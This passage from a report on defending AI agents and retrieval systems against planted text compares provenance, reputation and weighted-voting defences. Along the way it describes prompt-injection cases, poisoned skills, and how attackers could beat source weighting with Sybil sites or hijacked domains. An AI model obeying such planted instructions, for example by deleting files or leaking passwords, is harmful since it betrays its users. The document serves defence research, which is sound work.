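4. The interpreter stores the address with a label that records where it came from and who may see it.
5. Before sending the note, the interpreter checks the label against a security policy, which either allows or blocks the action.

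Suppose an outsider has posted a message instructing the assistant to delete the user's files. The planning model never receives it, and the second model can't delete anything. But the outsider could also post a false address for Bob, which the second model might return. The plan would still look correct, so the assistant would send the note to the outsider unless the policy blocked addresses taken from untrusted messages.

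This protection makes some tasks impossible. If Bob's real address appears only in those messages, a strict policy blocks it too, and the task fails even without an attack. Someone has to decide which sources each kind of action may use, and a policy that is too loose lets attacks through. CaMeL also checks its policies only when it reaches each action, so a long job can fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to check the whole plan before anything runs and have the planning model repair it if necessary, but this may reject some safe plans.

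Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a laboratory benchmark of planted instructions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes CaMeL's results there as strong but identifies gaps in how CaMeL tracks the influence of one piece of data on another. Filters that try to recognise hostile text have a worse record. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) cites research in which attackers broke many of them by adjusting their text to a known defence.

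The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) groups CaMeL with FIDES and several newer systems. FIDES labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness. A common difficulty is that labels spread. If everything an agent writes inherits the labels of everything it has read, the agent soon has nothing trusted left to act on. *Sightline* (2026) tries to keep only the labels of text that influenced an action. With a FIDES-style policy, it let through none of the 34 AgentDojo attack actions in the test. This is encouraging, but with only 34 attack actions, a system that lets through 8% of attacks would have about a one in twenty chance of the same result.

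*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines origin tracking with a check on whether the user's request authorises what an action would do. Across eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. It lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by at most three percentage points. The tested version can restore some blocked actions, so it lacks some of the formal guarantees of the stricter design. Most of the security improvement came from checking what the action would do, which suggests that knowing where text came from is less useful than knowing what the user asked for.

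Their paper also explains why reviewing an add-on in advance may not be enough. Two email skills can have identical code, but the written instructions in one tell the agent to include a password in the message. A check just before sending can examine the message, which doesn't exist yet when a registry reviews the skill.

CaMeLoT, Sightline and PACE are research systems, but some products already use simpler rules about origin. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent and Anthropic's workflow software, for example, both limit text from outsiders. Anthropic's limit would have stopped the planted issue title at Cline, but it would also have kept the agent from handling strangers' issues. Labels could have let the agent read and sort those issues while preventing it from installing anything they mentioned.

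### Testing provenance against the cases

The table assumes that the true origin was available and that somebody, or the agent's software, checked it.

| Case | What the check would have shown | Would it have stopped the attempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted issue title at Cline | A stranger wrote it | Only if strangers' text couldn't trigger commands |
| Altered Cline package | It didn't come from Cline's workflow | Yes, unless the thief controlled the workflow |
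| Forged approvals in GitHub issues | An outsider wrote them | Yes |
| Fake ESLint add-on | Its publisher hadn't made the original | Yes, if the user compared the publishers |
| Malicious skills on ClawHub | The account that uploaded them | No |
| Hostile line in jqwik | The real maintainer published it | No |
| Scam ad for military glasses | No compliance team had approved it | It would have exposed the false approval, but not the other lies |
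| Fake DeBank site | DeBank didn't run it | Yes, if the AI reader knew the real address |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons | The company wrote the request | Yes, if only the user's own words could change the memory |
| Germain's hot-dog ranking | Germain wrote it | No, though an answer could have named him as the source |
| Copies of the "bestselling" press release | They all came from one paid release | It would have stopped them counting as separate reports |
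| Pravda network | Its sites published the articles | No |
| Hidden notes to AI reviewers | The papers' authors submitted them | No |

Provenance works best when the planter pretends to be somebody else or uses a stolen credential. It can also show that hundreds of copies have one source. But many planters publish under their own names or from their own accounts, and a check of origin would confirm who wrote the text without showing whether it is honest.

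Refusing all text without a verified author would exclude many honest people, including those who report bugs under a pseudonym. It would also do little to stop dishonest ones, since a scammer can get a signing key or open an account as easily as anyone else. A verified name is more useful when the reader knows something about how that person has behaved before.

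## Reputation: deciding whose text an AI should trust

Reputation is the trust people give an author or source because of its past conduct or because others vouch for it. Open-source maintainers have always relied on it informally, reading a regular contributor's patch with less suspicion than a stranger's. In 2026 some began to keep machine-readable lists of trusted people.

### Vouch

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, announced a system called Vouch in early February 2026. He designed it to keep out worthless AI-generated pull requests, not planted text. According to the project's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026), the effort of understanding a codebase used to discourage most unqualified people from contributing, but AI tools have removed this barrier.

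A project that uses Vouch keeps a text file of account names. Maintainers can vouch for a newcomer, or denounce someone, by commenting on an issue or discussion. When somebody opens an issue or a pull request, an automated check looks up whether the author is vouched for, denounced or unknown. The project might then close everything from unknown accounts, or block only the denounced ones. Projects can also read each other's lists, so that a person trusted in one is automatically trusted in another. Hashimoto leaves the standards to each project, writing in the announcement, "I'm not the value police for the world" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Vouch*).

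Robles and German (2026) report in *Open Source Stewardship Communities* that a maintainer must vouch once for first-time contributors to Ghostty before they can send pull requests. Anyone can still open an issue or ask for a vouch. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) adds that, under the project's guide, each pull request should relate to an issue the maintainers have already accepted.

A project with Ghostty's rules and a triage agent would still be exposed to a planted issue like the one at Cline. Vouch can also close strangers' issues, but its check starts when an issue appears, as Cline's triage agent did, so such an agent could read the title before the issue is closed. Vouch also lets a project check the author first and start the agent only if the author passes, which is safer.

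There is little evidence of how many projects use Vouch. Its GitHub page had 3,024 stars eleven days after Hashimoto created it, but people can star a project out of interest without using it. That same month, the developer rosslazer presented an index of public Vouch lists in *Show HN*, a post on the discussion site Hacker News, and acknowledged that there was "so little adoption". Nobody seems to have published a count since.

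Other ways of restricting newcomers also seem uncommon. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined 281 policies on AI contributions and counted 188 measures against low-quality work. Only nine of these measures restricted new or outside contributors, and three publicly denounced people. By far the most common, with 91 cases, was closing bad pull requests with little or no review.

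### Agents that read only trusted text

A project can also leave its issue tracker open to everyone but limit what its agent reads. The simplest version is GitHub's lockdown mode, in which an agent working on a public project sees only issues, comments and other items from people who can change the code. This keeps out text planted by strangers, but it also keeps out nearly all bug reports from users.

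GitHub's Agentic Workflows have a more flexible filter. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes four levels of trust, and a project chooses the lowest level that its agent may read.

| Lowest level allowed | What the agent can read | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | Code and pull requests that the project has accepted | Reviewing or reorganising code |
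| Approved | The above, plus text from owners, members and collaborators | Updating documentation |
| Unapproved | The above, plus text from past and first-time contributors | Sorting new issues |
| None | Everything except text from blocked accounts | Detecting spam, with a person reviewing the results |

Public projects default to the "approved" level, according to GitHub's documentation. That is too strict for some jobs. The maintenance agent in GitHub's *Example* uses "unapproved" so that it can read newcomers' issues, but it still can't read a report from an ordinary user with no previous connection to the project. A maintainer can let such a report through by adding a label or, in some setups, an emoji reaction, which approves that report without giving its author any lasting trust.

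The filter works on material that the agent fetches through GitHub's tools. It might have missed the planted title at Cline, because Cline's workflow pasted the title directly into the agent's instructions. GitHub Next also acknowledges that the filter can't prevent leaks from one repository to another, as happened in the GitLost demonstration, and that it would still approve comments from a maintainer's hijacked account.

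### Unequal votes for sources

The web has no maintainer who can say which sites to trust, so a search engine has to estimate each site's reliability, for example from its past accuracy or from how many respected sites link to it. An AI system can then give more weight to passages from reliable sites.

Suppose a chatbot retrieves ten passages about the price of a garden-bin subscription. Six are planted and list it as free, while four are genuine and list it at £52. If every passage counts equally, the false price wins by 6 to 4. But if the planted passages are on unknown sites with a weight of 0.1 each, and the genuine ones are on established sites with a weight of 0.8 each, the false price scores 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 and the true price wins with 4 × 0.8 = 3.2.

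Before a system can count passages as votes, it has to work out which ones agree. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has a language model answer the question from each passage separately. A second model then checks the answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other and writes the final answer from that group.

This basic version uses the search ranking only to choose between groups of equal size. In the bin example it would keep the six planted passages, however low they ranked. Shen and colleagues prove that the method works with a perfect contradiction checker if fewer than half of the passages are planted. If the checker is imperfect, their guarantee holds only when at most a fifth are planted.

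Their method for larger collections makes more use of the ranking. It draws 20 random pairs of passages, favoring higher-ranked ones, and has the model answer the question using each pair. It then looks for the largest consistent group of answers. With the weights in the bin example, about 14 of the 20 pairs would contain only honest passages, compared with about three if every passage were equally likely to be drawn.

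Shen and colleagues tested this in the laboratory on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events. For each question, the model, Mistral 7B, received 50 passages, one of which contained a planted instruction. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

| Rank of the planted passage | No defence | RobustRAG, which ignores rank | Weighted sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None planted | 67% | 51% | 72% |
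| 1st | 41% | 48% | 54% |
| 25th | 20% | 51% | 68% |
| 50th | 9% | 51% | 72% |

Weighting's large gain in the bottom row follows almost directly from the design. Each passage was 10% less likely to come up than the one ranked just above it, so the sampling would have included the last passage for only about one question in 44. Mistral 7B also did unusually badly in that row without a defence, apparently because it is influenced most by the end of its input. With the planted passage last, GPT-4o mini still got 55% right without a defence and 77% with weighted sampling.

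First place is a harder test, because a passage there appears in about four of the 20 pairs on average. Weighted sampling still did better than RobustRAG, by 54% to 48%. But all the scores on RealtimeQA are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 questions, so a gap of six points is weak evidence. The two defences also differ in ways other than their use of rank, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

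When the task was to write a biography, the weights could make the results worse. With the planted passage ranked first, Mistral 7B scored 57.5 out of 100 with weighted sampling and 67.9 with no defence. A system that gives more weight to its top result is more vulnerable when that result is planted.

Shen and colleagues expect this to be rare, because search engine companies have spent more than two decades learning to keep spam out of top positions. But in Luo and Chen's product searches, more than half of the first-place pages were on sites where any account holder can post. For searches like those, a high rank may be better evidence about the site than about whoever wrote the text.

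### How planters gain weight

If the six planted passages in the bin example were also on sites with a weight of 0.8, the false claim would win again, by 4.8 to 3.2. The ratio is still 6 to 4 because weighting makes no difference when both sides have the same weight. The false claim could win even if the planted passages had a somewhat lower weight than the other four.

| What the planter does | Planted total | Honest total |
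|---|---|---|
| Adds unknown sites until there are 33 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Moves four of the six passages to established sites | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Hijacks two of the four honest sites | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Chooses a question that no honest site covers | 0.6 | 0 |

A Sybil attack, which adds many fake identities, defeats any system that gives newcomers a little weight and in which new identities are very easy to create. The Pravda network already has far more than 33 sites. A system could count sites with a common owner as one, but it would first have to find out who owns them.

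The index of Vouch lists had a similar weakness. It gave each person a score, gave more weight to vouches from projects with many stars, and was meant to eventually approve contributors automatically. A Hacker News reader objected that someone could create many projects to vouch for themselves and buy stars to make each vouch count for more. The reader suggested rewarding people for vouches from many different projects, but that works only if the projects are independent.

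Buying or hijacking an established account or domain is more efficient than building a reputation, because the attacker gets one that someone else earned over years. Hijacking an honest site is especially effective, because the planted text gains weight that would otherwise have gone to honest text. The altered Cline package had this advantage because it appeared under the company's own name. Some planters can get a site's standing without breaking in. The paid press release about the "bestselling" book ended up on well-known news sites, so a system that weights whole sites would have given it the same weight as the sites' own articles.

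Weights also fail when the planted page is the only one that answers the question. Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking, for example, would have determined the answer even with a weight of 0.1. A system could decline to answer when the total weight is too low, but it would then also decline many obscure questions that a small honest site had answered correctly.

### Patience and xz Utils

Someone who plants text can also earn a good reputation honestly and then abuse it. The standard example is an attack on xz Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, though that attack involved no text aimed at AI readers.

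In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches to the project, which Lasse Collin maintained largely alone and in his spare time. In 2022 several little-known accounts complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer. Many investigators suspect these accounts were part of the plot. Jia Tan took on more and more of the work and became a co-maintainer.

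In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a hidden backdoor that would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in late March after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux, and most servers never received it. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

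A reputation check would have made this attack easier, because Jia Tan had done more than two years of good work and had the real maintainer's trust. The account would have been vouched for on a Vouch list, and GitHub's filter would have let an agent read everything the account wrote. Freund had no reason to doubt Jia Tan, and found the backdoor by investigating what the software did.

The attack needed years of skilled work, which probably limits how many people will try it. AI may reduce that work, since one person with several agents could send small, useful patches from many accounts at once. Planting a false claim is also easier than hiding a backdoor. Someone might run a reliable local news site for two years and then publish one lie when it matters.

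### Starting with no standing

Reputation systems have to give newcomers little trust because a new account is usually free. If unknown people started with full trust, anyone whom a project had denounced could return under another name. Honest newcomers are therefore trusted less because of people who abandon their old accounts.

In June 2026, Digital Today's *GitHub limits pull requests to curb low quality code in AI era* reported concerns that GitHub's new restrictions would make a first contribution harder. Robles and German argue that maintainers using Vouch may mostly vouch for people who resemble them, because people tend to form relationships with others like themselves. Future maintainers come from the people who are vouched for, so the bias could persist for years. The Hacker News reader also pointed out that the Vouch index would reward a small contribution to a famous project more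 than the same work on an obscure one, which could draw people away from small projects.

These are predictions by observers, and nobody has measured how many newcomers gave up because of such rules. Hora and colleagues say the effect on legitimate contributors is unclear. It would be hard to measure, because a person who reads the rules and leaves creates no record. The present system also harms newcomers, since an overloaded maintainer may close a beginner's pull request without reading it.

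Small websites have the same problem. Suppose four village newsletters with a weight of 0.1 each correctly report that a road is closed, while one national site with a weight of 0.8 says it is open. The wrong answer wins by 0.8 to 0.4, although the newsletters are better placed to know about a local road.

Reputation scores could undervalue honest sites most in minority languages. Fewer sites can link to a site in a small language, and a rating company is less likely to have reviewed it. The Pravda network publishes in dozens of languages, and in a small one, an honest local site may be the only source that contradicts it. If the scores rely mainly on links and ratings in English, that site could start no higher than the network's pages. A fairer system would compare sources within a language and a subject, and would treat a lack of evidence about a site differently from evidence that it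 has published falsehoods.

### Trials, appeals and narrower trust

A project can give newcomers a chance by limiting how much they can do at first. GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) describes a cap on an outsider's open pull requests, from which a project can exempt people who have proved reliable. If the cap is one, a stranger can still show good work, but can't send 50 pull requests before anyone has read the first.

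In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, Choinière (2026) says he left the list of exemptions empty for GRASS, a free mapping program, so that the cap on open pull requests would still apply if someone hijacked a close collaborator's account. But the cap doesn't apply to anyone with permission to change the code, so it wouldn't have restrained Jia Tan. A cap on quantity also does little against planted text, because a single issue can be enough.

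Appeals are more difficult. Vouch lets a maintainer record a reason for denouncing someone and remove the entry later, but each project decides whether and how to hear appeals. Ghostty's policy allows other projects to use its public list of denounced people. A mistake on that list could therefore shut someone out of projects where they have never done anything wrong, and a successful appeal would help only if those projects updated their own lists. In a project with one maintainer, that maintainer would hear appeals against their own decisions.

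Trust can also be limited to one task. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced rules that let a project accept code from someone without letting that person start its automated workflows. Similarly, the levels in GitHub's filter let a stranger's report reach an agent that sorts issues but not one that changes code. An AI search system could trust a village newsletter about a road closure but not about a new medicine.

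This limits the damage from most misplaced trust, but someone has to hold the most dangerous permissions. At xz Utils, Jia Tan had earned the right to publish releases. Requiring a second maintainer to approve every release might have helped, but the only other maintainer, Collin, had needed help because he had too little time.
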